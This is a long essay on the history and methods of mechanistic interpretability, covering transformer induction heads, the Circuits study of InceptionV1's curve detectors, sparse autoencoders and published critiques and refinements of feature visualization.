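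"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is also careful about claiming to "fully understand" the one-layer model. No hidden algorithm remained, but the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. The paper compares this to understanding how a huge database works without knowing all its contents.

#### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that their small models used this mainly to form what they named induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a text, for example, and the model reaches "Mr" again, an induction head raises the probability that it predicts "Dursley" next, assuming each word is one token.

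1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the position of "Dursley", it adds the information that the previous token was "Mr".
2. A head in the second layer compares the current token, "Mr", with this added information at earlier positions. It finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The same head copies "Dursley", which raises its score as the next token.

If the heads match repeated tokens in this way, they should also work on nonsense. The researchers tested this with a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, so that knowing which words go together could not help the model. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text.

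"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports a check of the weights. An induction head needs one matrix that matches identical tokens and another that copies them, and the induction heads scored at the extreme end on both measures. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong connections to the first layer, so the paper considers whether the check was circular. It argues, reasonably, that strength alone would not have made the connections match and copy. The later correction of the faulty diagram complicated this account by showing that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

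#### What carried over from vision

The general plan came from the Circuits thread. *Visualizing Weights* had argued that a weight means little until one knows what it connects. In a vision model, researchers first had to work out what the neurons on each side did. In the attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues could follow every path to tokens at both ends, which made transformers easier to study than InceptionV1 in this respect.

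They also showed that a convolution is a special case of attention. A head that always attends to the position one step back works like one square in a convolutional filter, and a set of such heads with different fixed offsets reproduces the whole filter. Most heads attend to different positions depending on the text, so the correspondence is only partial. Another precedent was the CLIP study, in which Goh and colleagues had examined how signals from the image and language halves multiply together, since attention scores also come from multiplying two signals.

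The group's main disappointment was the neurons in the MLP layers. It found few it could interpret, apart from some about 5% of the way through the model that responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so less than a third of a real model could be explained without them. The researchers had reasons to expect better. The layers apply a function to each neuron separately, which should encourage the model to give a feature its own neuron, and they have four times as many neurons as there are entries in the list of numbers passed between layers.

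Amodei later wrote that the group found some clear neurons for words and concepts, but that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche". In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that transformers show much more superposition than vision models. He still introduced mechanistic interpretability with curve and car detectors from InceptionV1, because those examples had held up.

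The researchers ran into this obstacle after they had moved to language models, so it can't be why Olah stopped working on image models, where the old methods were still producing results in March 2021.

The December paper also fits poorly with the argument about playing catch-up. Its two-layer models without MLPs are far smaller than GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and a university laboratory could have trained them. But the paper reports that experiments on large models informed its framework and that induction heads also appeared in large models. With access to those models, the researchers could tell which small-scale findings were worth pursuing. Outsiders could repeat the small-scale work, and several groups reproduced the main results on induction heads.

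### The researchers who stayed at OpenAI

Goh, Cammarata, Voss and Petrov kept their access to CLIP, Microscope and the computers used for the vision work. They had lost a leader who "actively mentored each member of the team", according to the CLIP paper's credits, but they had the skills to continue. The team's remaining Circuits articles came out by April 2021.

Two years later Cammarata and Goh co-wrote OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the older GPT-2. They were now studying language models but still went through the network neuron by neuron, an approach Olah's group had set aside in its first transformer paper. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also credits Goh, Petrov and Voss. That report names several hundred people, and GPT-4 accepts images as well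 as text, so a credit is only weak evidence of what each of them was studying.

Anthropic's founding can't fully explain the change, because researchers who never joined the company also turned to language. They may have followed Olah's example, since the two groups stayed in touch. The transformer paper, for instance, thanks Goh, Cammarata and Voss for comments, conversations or support. They also worked at OpenAI, whose best-known models processed text. Either influence could have drawn them away from vision even if nothing was wrong with the tools they had used there.

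## The unfinished study of InceptionV1

By the time the Circuits researchers turned to language models, they had published a catalogue of about a tenth of InceptionV1. On the thread's home page, Distill described the much larger aim of going through the network "neuron by neuron" to work out what each of its roughly 10,000 neurons does and how it connects to the others. The editors invited short papers on single circuits or small families of neurons, topics they admitted were unusually small for machine learning papers.

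### What the nine articles covered

The opening article, *Zoom In*, claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights between features form meaningful circuits, and that the same features and circuits appear in different networks. The second article sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. Two more articles examined the neurons that detect curves, and another examined those that detect a change from fine to coarse texture. Three others described patterns across many neurons, such as the stripes in *Weight Banding*. *Visualizing Weights* explained the group's methods.

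The researchers treated InceptionV1 as twelve layers, three plain ones followed by nine blocks of parallel branches. The five layers they catalogued contain 1,056 neurons. Some of these neurons were later the subject of their own article, while others were studied for only a few minutes. The fifth layer, mixed3b, already contained many neurons that the group struggled to describe. Some seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

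The group thought it understood far more neurons than it had catalogued. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If "early vision" means the five catalogued layers, more than 2,000 of the neurons the team understood were in later layers, which the thread never catalogued. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, April 2021) still had no full classification of the sixth layer, mixed4a, so the published catalogue had not gained a layer in a year.

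At least two planned articles never appeared in the thread. The group began one paper on curve detectors, then split it into three, covering the detectors' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. Only the first two were published. The third would have tested the claim that different networks form the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues admitted in *Zoom In* that they had only anecdotal evidence for this claim.

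*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly filled this gap. It describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The researchers found similar neurons in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the networks whose weights they analysed, these neurons combined the same two signals, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture. This is good evidence about one family of neurons, but it is little evidence about the later layers, where features are more specialised.

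The other missing article was about the dog-head circuit sketched in *Zoom In*. In this circuit, InceptionV1 detects heads facing left and heads facing right along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers and then join in a neuron that responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues planned to return to the circuit and test their account by editing its weights. Olah describes one such edit in his slides. When the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right.

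The study went unfinished despite outside interest. The project's Slack channel had more than 300 members in 2020, about 20 of them active, and more than 600 by January 2021. Around ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits in 2020, and Olah mentioned several unpublished drafts. The thread's home page still includes the phrase "expect more articles".

### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

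The group studied one part of the network much more closely than any other. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten neurons in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle and responds less and less as the curve turns away from it. The network builds them up over five layers:

1. The first layer contains Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge at a certain angle with light on one side and dark on the other.
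2. The second layer combines Gabor filters that are negatives of each other, so its neurons respond to an edge whichever side is darker.
3. The third layer assembles short edges into lines and very small curves.
4. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has early curve detectors. They are imperfect, because each also responds weakly to its curve turned by 180 degrees, an effect that the researchers call an echo.
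5. In mixed3b, each full curve detector looks at a patch of the previous layer five positions wide and five high. Its positive weights trace the shape of the curve it detects. At every point along that path, an early curve at a similar angle excites the neuron and one at the opposite angle inhibits it.

An early detector may respond weakly to an upside-down curve. The full detectors have no such echo, presumably because the early detectors for upside-down curves respond strongly and their inhibition cancels it out.

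The ten neurons use nearly the same wiring, turned to different angles. Let x_φ(p) be the activity of the early detector for angle φ at position p in the patch, and let W_φ→θ(p) be its weight to the full detector for angle θ. Early curves then contribute this much to the full detector's score:

score from early curves = Σ_φ Σ_p W_φ→θ(p) · x_φ(p)

If the wiring is symmetrical, turning both detectors by an angle α turns the pattern of weights with them:

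W_φ+α→θ+α(R_α p) = W_φ→θ(p)

Here R_α p is the position p rotated by α around the centre of the patch. Only the difference between the two angles matters, so anyone who understands the wiring of one curve detector also understands the others.

Suppose each layer had ten curve detectors at evenly spaced angles. They would form 100 pairs, each with a grid of 25 weights, for a total of 2,500 weights. If the symmetry were perfect, ten grids, or 250 weights, would be enough to describe them all. The real symmetry is only approximate. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing, and they illustrate the curve circuit with four detectors chosen for their clean weights. The grids are also a simplification, since each merges two successive steps of the network and ignores the cut-off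 at zero between them.

Olah and colleagues also tested whether the families were more than a convenient way of sorting neurons. They trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. Nobody had tuned the network, so it classified images very badly, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's families for curves, object boundaries and parted fur.

### Testing the account by writing the weights

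*Zoom In* lists seven ways to check that a neuron detects curves. Four concern its behaviour: researchers generate an image that excites it, collect photographs that excite it, test it on artificial curves, and rotate a photograph to see whether the next neuron in the family starts firing in its place. The other three concern its wiring: researchers read the algorithm from the weights, look at which later neurons use the output, and write a replacement by hand.

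In a behavioural test of a single neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations nearly always came from curves, and some simple drawings of curves activated the neuron 24 standard deviations more than an average image did. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers weighted each image by how much it activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, which is plausible because many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. Still, the 55% figure leaves more room for a secondary function than the strongest examples suggest.

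As a harder test of their account of how the circuit works, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version in *Curve Circuits*, writing the weights by hand. Olah had begun the work with a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of angles and sizes, though they handled colour and texture less well.

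Doing this required more than attaching plausible labels to neurons. The result shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves, though InceptionV1's neurons may also do other things. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

The authors expected the curve family to take a week to study, but it took months. *Curve Detectors* argues that this is less alarming than it sounds, because they understood the basics at first glance and a quick look usually reveals a family's main function. A small team could therefore have given every neuron in InceptionV1 a rough label, but an account as thorough as the one for curves would have taken many years at that pace.

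### Was the network too small, or the method too slow?

In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah called scale "the main downside of circuits" and the objection that scared him most. He said the largest circuit understood so far had 50,000 parameters. This was the circuit for curves, and symmetry had simplified it about 50-fold, leaving something like 1,000 independent numbers to explain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit.

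The gap is much smaller for InceptionV1, which has only several million parameters. The curve circuit is roughly a hundredth of the network, and the team already had a reasonable idea of what 3,000 neurons did. A researcher who worried mainly about scale would have had good reason to stay with InceptionV1, since GPT-3 is tens of thousands of times larger. Moving to language models widened the gap, so the gap can't by itself explain why the group left vision.

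Finishing InceptionV1 may still have come to seem less worthwhile. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one purpose of the circuits work was to show that people could understand neural networks at all, so that society would invest in finding ways to do it on a larger scale. Research on the curve circuit had already shown this, and explaining another 7,000 neurons would have added less. Yet in 2020 Olah had challenged the field to fully understand a single network, named InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate, and predicted that success would "profoundly change dialogue around neural networks". Nobody had succeeded by the time the group moved on.

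Olah was more than 50% optimistic about closing the gap, for several reasons. Larger models might have cleaner features because they have more room for them. Repeated patterns might save as much work elsewhere as rotation had saved for curves. Researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body, and closely examine only those that mattered for safety. If these approaches failed, society could assign a thousand people to audit an important model. He also considered having AI systems do the analysis, but in 2021 he thought the proposals were too immature.

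The hope for repeated patterns was the hardest to carry over to language. Curve detectors come in rotated copies because curves in photographs occur at every angle, but rotation does not apply to text. Language models may have symmetries of their own, but the 50-fold saving applied to one family of neurons in early vision and gave little guidance on what to expect from text.

Many neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which made the network harder to study. One in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't tell which matter. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge and hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into a larger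 one whose features each had a single meaning.

### The return to InceptionV1

In 2023, research on language models produced a tool of roughly this kind, the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a much larger set. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers that the Circuits group had catalogued, with two to eight times as many features as neurons.

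Researchers had already studied the curve family closely, which made it a good place to look for features they had missed. *Curve Detectors* had reported two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles covered by the ten curve neurons in mixed3b, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped to fill them. Gorton repeated the 2020 test with drawn curves on the autoencoder's features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. InceptionV1 already had detectors for those angles, but they were spread over several neurons, so nobody studying the network one neuron at a time would have seen them.

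Gorton then examined one of the double curve neurons. It split mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third that was still a double curve. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature shrank and the two single curve features grew. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also influences which features an autoencoder learns.

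Other neurons also became clearer. One second-layer neuron, left unclassified in the 2020 catalogue, turned out to contribute to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A neuron in mixed3b that responded to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and offered these cases as examples, without measuring how many neurons became clearer.

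Gorton's work also refined an earlier finding about how InceptionV1 organises its neurons. The layer mixed3b has four parallel branches. In 2021, Voss and colleagues found all 30 of its curve-related neurons in one branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰. Gorton first trained an autoencoder on that branch alone, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. A later autoencoder for the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its weight in that branch. The most concentrated features were still disproportionately curve detectors, so the 2021 result held up, but the branches were less sharply divided than single neurons had suggested.

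In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the five layers after mixed3b, from mixed4a to mixed4e, which were missing from the catalogue. Voss and colleagues had tentatively suggested in 2021 that one branch of mixed4a specialised in complex shapes, and Bozoukov found features consistent with this. In the next two layers, the corresponding branch mostly held features for animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. Later in the network, it held features for body parts and kinds of dog.

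Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three of these layers. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right both feed a feature for animal faces, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*, which also combines left-facing and right-facing features. There is much less evidence for this circuit than for curves. Bozoukov found connections by removing a feature's activity and seeing what changed most in the next layer, showed selected examples, and did not try to rebuild the circuit by hand. Gorton separately explored the network's last layer, mixed5b, and, according to Bozoukov, found interpretable features in its polysemantic neurons and a circuit leading into it from the previous layer.

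These results are strong evidence that there was more to learn from InceptionV1. The best-studied family in the network was missing members, and two authors working separately found new structure in both the catalogued and uncatalogued layers. But they relied on a tool that did not exist in this form in 2021. If the Circuits group had stayed, its progress on the later layers would probably have been slow until someone dealt with polysemantic neurons, so technical difficulty may have made a new subject more appealing.

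That difficulty doesn't explain why the two articles never appeared. The group had begun the curve comparison as part of an existing paper, and its methods had already worked for texture changes across several networks. It had also edited the dog-head circuit at least once and seen the predicted errors. The group could have pursued both articles with the tools of 2020, so it's more likely that the researchers had turned to other work than that the research had failed.

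## Feature visualization as a method

Feature visualization can more plausibly be called technically obsolete than any other tool the Circuits researchers used in 2020. Later studies found that photographs often explain a neuron better than generated images do, that someone who controls a network can make its generated images misleading, and that the standard method works poorly on newer image models. When Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, only the comparison with photographs was public, and it had come out two months earlier.

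### How the algorithm works

Feature visualization keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to work by Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the simplest version. A program starts with an image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Repeating this many times, a procedure known as gradient ascent, finds a local peak that may not be the highest one.

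On its own, gradient ascent rarely gives a useful picture. It tends to find fine speckled patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look like noise to a person and don't occur in photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert linked these patterns to adversarial examples and described several ways to suppress them. The following formula combines the main ones:

score(z) = E_τ[a(τ(x))] − λR(x), where x = F⁻¹(w · z)

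Here x is the image and a is the neuron's activation, averaged over all positions. The program stores x as a list of numbers, z, rather than as pixels. These numbers describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹, adds the waves together, and w gives the broad ones more influence. τ is a random transformation, such as a slight rotation, and E_τ averages over these transformations. R is a penalty for unnatural images, for example one that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength. The standard pictures in the 2017 article relied on the waves and the random transformations, while many other versions also use penalties.

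One step goes as follows:

1. The program turns z into an image. It also converts the colours, because it works with colour combinations that vary independently of each other in photographs.
2. It pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.
3. It runs the network on the result and computes the score.
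4. It works backwards through the network, the transformations and the Fourier transform to find how each number in z affects the score.
5. It updates z in the direction that raises the score: z ← z + η · ∂score/∂z, where η is the step size.

The 2017 recipe repeats this 2,560 times with a step size of 0.05.

The waves help because broad ones grow faster than fine ones. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and the neuron is equally sensitive to both, the broad wave's number in z changes ten times as much at each step. Each change also has ten times the effect on the image, so the broad wave grows 100 times as fast. The article used an optimiser called Adam, which evens out the steps and makes the ratio smaller. Fine detail can still appear if the neuron consistently responds to it. The random transformations counter speckled patterns that excite a neuron only when they line up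 exactly with the network's filters, since these patterns lose their effect once the image shifts by a pixel.

The main argument for generating images is that photographs show the cause of a neuron's response alongside whatever happens to accompany it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a neuron that detects feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A generated image should contain only what makes the neuron respond.

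Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that a single picture shows only one extreme example and can mislead. For one neuron, the picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, with an added reward for making them differ, and some of the new ones had no eyes. The neuron apparently responded to the texture of fur. They checked this reading against photographs, which supported it, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. They wrote that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

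### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2020) was the first published test of whether feature visualizations help people predict what neurons in a network will do. It used InceptionV1 and the 2017 visualization method. In the main version, each participant saw nine images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that have the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either synthetic or photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

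Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues published *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* in June 2021, six months after the departures from OpenAI. They tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a neuron to respond. They took a photograph that excites a neuron of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square hid what the neuron responded to most, while the other reduced its response as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more, so guessing would again give 50%. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images.

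| Test | No reference images | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | — | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% |

In the first of these studies, the synthetic pictures clearly worked, but photographs worked better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage held for both experts and beginners, and for neurons chosen because their pictures looked clear. With a single reference image instead of 18, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs.

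One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a network handles real images. That is a good answer for someone cataloguing InceptionV1, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know how a network reacts to inputs unlike its training data. They also warned that they had designed the test for the best possible performance, taking test images from the extremes of each neuron's range, so their scores probably overstate how well people understand a neuron.

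The occlusion test weakened the case for the method more, because the method's supposed advantage over photographs was that it isolates causes. Synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Participants without any reference images scored 60%, and a simple rule of keeping the main object visible scored 63%. A mixed set of five photographs and four synthetic pictures was no better than either kind alone, which weakens the defence that the two work best together. The two lead authors took the test themselves and did only slightly better, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. But the occluding squares had a fixed size and shape, so they could cover the important part of an image only roughly.

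In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether newer and larger vision models are easier to interpret. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

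Newer models were no easier to understand. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine models, and slightly lower for the most recent designs than for InceptionV1. Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs for every model on which the researchers tried both. A network trained to resist adversarial examples gave better synthetic pictures than its ordinary counterpart, but they were still less helpful than photographs.

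The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures and also dropped sharply with photographs. Part of the problem may therefore be the assumption underlying the experiment that a single neuron has one clear meaning.

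### Misleading pictures

In June 2023, two and a half years after Olah left OpenAI, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's feature visualizations can have nothing to do with how it processes photographs. They added a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that neuron F detects feathers and neuron D detects doughnuts. The circuit also contains a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. A new neuron, A, combines them, with k standing for some large number:

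A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 5, a photograph gives E = 1, so the first term is zero and A equals 5, the output of the feather detector. A synthetic image gives E = 0, so the second term is zero and A equals 3, the output of the doughnut detector. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because feature visualization starts from noise and its images never look quite like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to scramble the visualizations of a whole layer, and InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

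They also did this without a detector. In ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, they added units that stay inactive on photographs but respond to the unusually high activations that feature visualization causes. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 neurons in one layer, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

Both tricks require control of the network. They matter to a regulator inspecting a model that its developer might have altered, but nobody suspects Google of tampering with InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues devised a different check for ordinary networks. If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network identifies cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar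 as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

A generated picture should score somewhat below 1, because it leaves out backgrounds and other things that photographs of a class share. A score near 0 in layers that detect parts of objects is still a poor result. The check covered only the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. The Circuits researchers' published catalogue covered the first five layers, so the result doesn't directly contradict their descriptions of curves and textures.

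The paper also proves a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Feature visualization at best finds the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activation, and these say very little about the inputs in between. Take two made-up neurons with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. A perfect feature visualization would therefore give identical results for the two, even though for the input (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. Of the types of function they examined, only constant functions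 and straight lines with a single input can be predicted exactly with certainty.

This result is about what feature visualization can guarantee, so it doesn't show that pictures of real neurons usually mislead. The photographs that excite a neuron most are also extreme examples and have much the same limitation. Reading a neuron's weights gives researchers more evidence. The curve studies used seven checks, including feature visualization and reading the weights. Geirhos and colleagues called feature visualization useful and recommended it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They also advised combining it with photographs, though they noted that an adversary can manipulate those too.

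Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all four of these critical studies, so the studies aren't independent of one another. In 2023, a different group that was trying to improve the method also supported the criticism.

### Newer image models

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In December 2022, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues reported in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that feature visualization fails on the parts of these models that control attention, where it gives noisy patterns that look alike in early and late layers. It worked much better on the neurons of the feed-forward layers, the equivalent of a language model's MLP layers. In their main model, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons, while other parts of the model use 768 numbers per patch. They suggested that the larger number of neurons lets the model keep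 features separate.

Researchers visualized neurons in 38 models and paired each picture with the photographs that most strongly activated the same neuron. One picture resembled gravel. The matching photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active over the stones but not the lizard. In a transformer-based version of CLIP, they found neurons for abstract subjects such as music and death.

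Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel doubted that these pictures came from the same method. One step adds strong random noise to the image, which they thought amounted to a random search for something that excites the neuron. When they reduced or removed the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again, so they left vision transformers out of their tests of synthetic pictures. They also found that settings tuned for InceptionV1 worked poorly on other convolutional networks, and that the best settings could differ between two neurons in the same layer.

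Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, traced the problem to the waves. For a vision transformer, the 2017 recipe puts far more energy into fine waves than photographs contain, however many random transformations the researcher adds. The authors didn't see this in older networks. Their method, MACO, separates each wave's strength from its phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall:

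x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

MACO fixes the strengths, r, at their average in real photographs and changes only the phases, φ, so the optimiser can't add extra fine detail. People rely more on phase than on strength to recognise objects, so fixing the strengths should lose little that matters to a viewer.

The authors tested whether other networks recognised the pictures. With each method, they made 500 pictures for a newer version of ResNet, each meant to show one class. An older network, VGG16, named the right class for 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of those from the 2017 recipe. The authors also repeated the occlusion test with 174 people and three networks. MACO's pictures helped participants significantly more than the older ones, which gave no significant benefit over seeing no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest network to understand.

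This is the best evidence that the 2017 recipe had become outdated for newer models, and it comes from people with no stake in the earlier criticism. It doesn't show that MACO is better than photographs, because the study had no condition with photographs. Fel and colleagues also cautioned that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may have to look unnatural.

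*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reported that MACO still produced repetitive patterns on modern networks, and proposed an alternative. VITAL adjusts the image until activity in the network's earlier layers is distributed roughly as it is for a set of real images that excite the neuron, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. It also gives more weight to activity that contributes to the neuron's response. Without this weighting, a picture meant to explain a beak detector might include grass, because photographs of birds often contain it. In the paper's user study, people found VITAL's pictures easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But VITAL relies on photographs, so it loses some of the independence from them that was the original reason for using feature visualization.

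Other researchers use image generators to make the pictures realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a generator produce an image exciting the chosen neuron. The drawback, which the 2017 article had already identified, is that a viewer can't tell which parts of a picture reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that expressing an image as a prompt loses information. It also criticises hand-designed penalties for introducing their own biases and proposes a replacement for both approaches.

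The basic method is also still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, with penalties and random transformations similar to those used in earlier work. In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses it with a network that predicts brain scans to generate images meant to activate regions of the human visual cortex.

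A practice from language research has spread to vision. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) explains a feature by showing the patches of real images that activate it most, as language researchers do with tokens. Whole photographs were often uninformative for early layers, because a feature might respond to a single patch.

### Why it doesn't transfer simply to text

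Feature visualization is hard to apply to text because gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that a program can adjust gradually, but the result usually matches no real token. The neuron may hardly respond once the program rounds the result to the nearest token.

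Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, got round this by letting each position hold a mixture of words that the program gradually pushes towards a single word. On a model called Imaginet, the method found short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than anything found by a simple search of a text collection. According to Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, a similar approach failed on BERT, a larger language model.

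Thompson and colleagues had more success with a technique from research on attacking language models. They looked for a prompt t that maximises

score(t) = f(t) − λS(t)

where f is the neuron's activation and S is the average surprise of a language model at each successive token. Without the second term the search produces gibberish, just as it produces speckles in images. Because the best balance varies from neuron to neuron, the program runs with eight values of λ at once:

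1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each position in a prompt, it uses the gradient to estimate which 512 tokens would raise the score most.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of these candidates.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each value of λ.

The program repeats the last three steps 300 times and so tries nearly 77,000 variants. The gradient only narrows down the possible replacements, and the program has to test whether they work.

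The paper examines one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, in detail. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". It responds even more strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would be very unlikely to find. Feature visualization had the same advantage with images. But the search for these prompts is unreliable. In 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The prompts it found also give a one-sided view of the neuron, which responds to many unrelated things at activations below 5.

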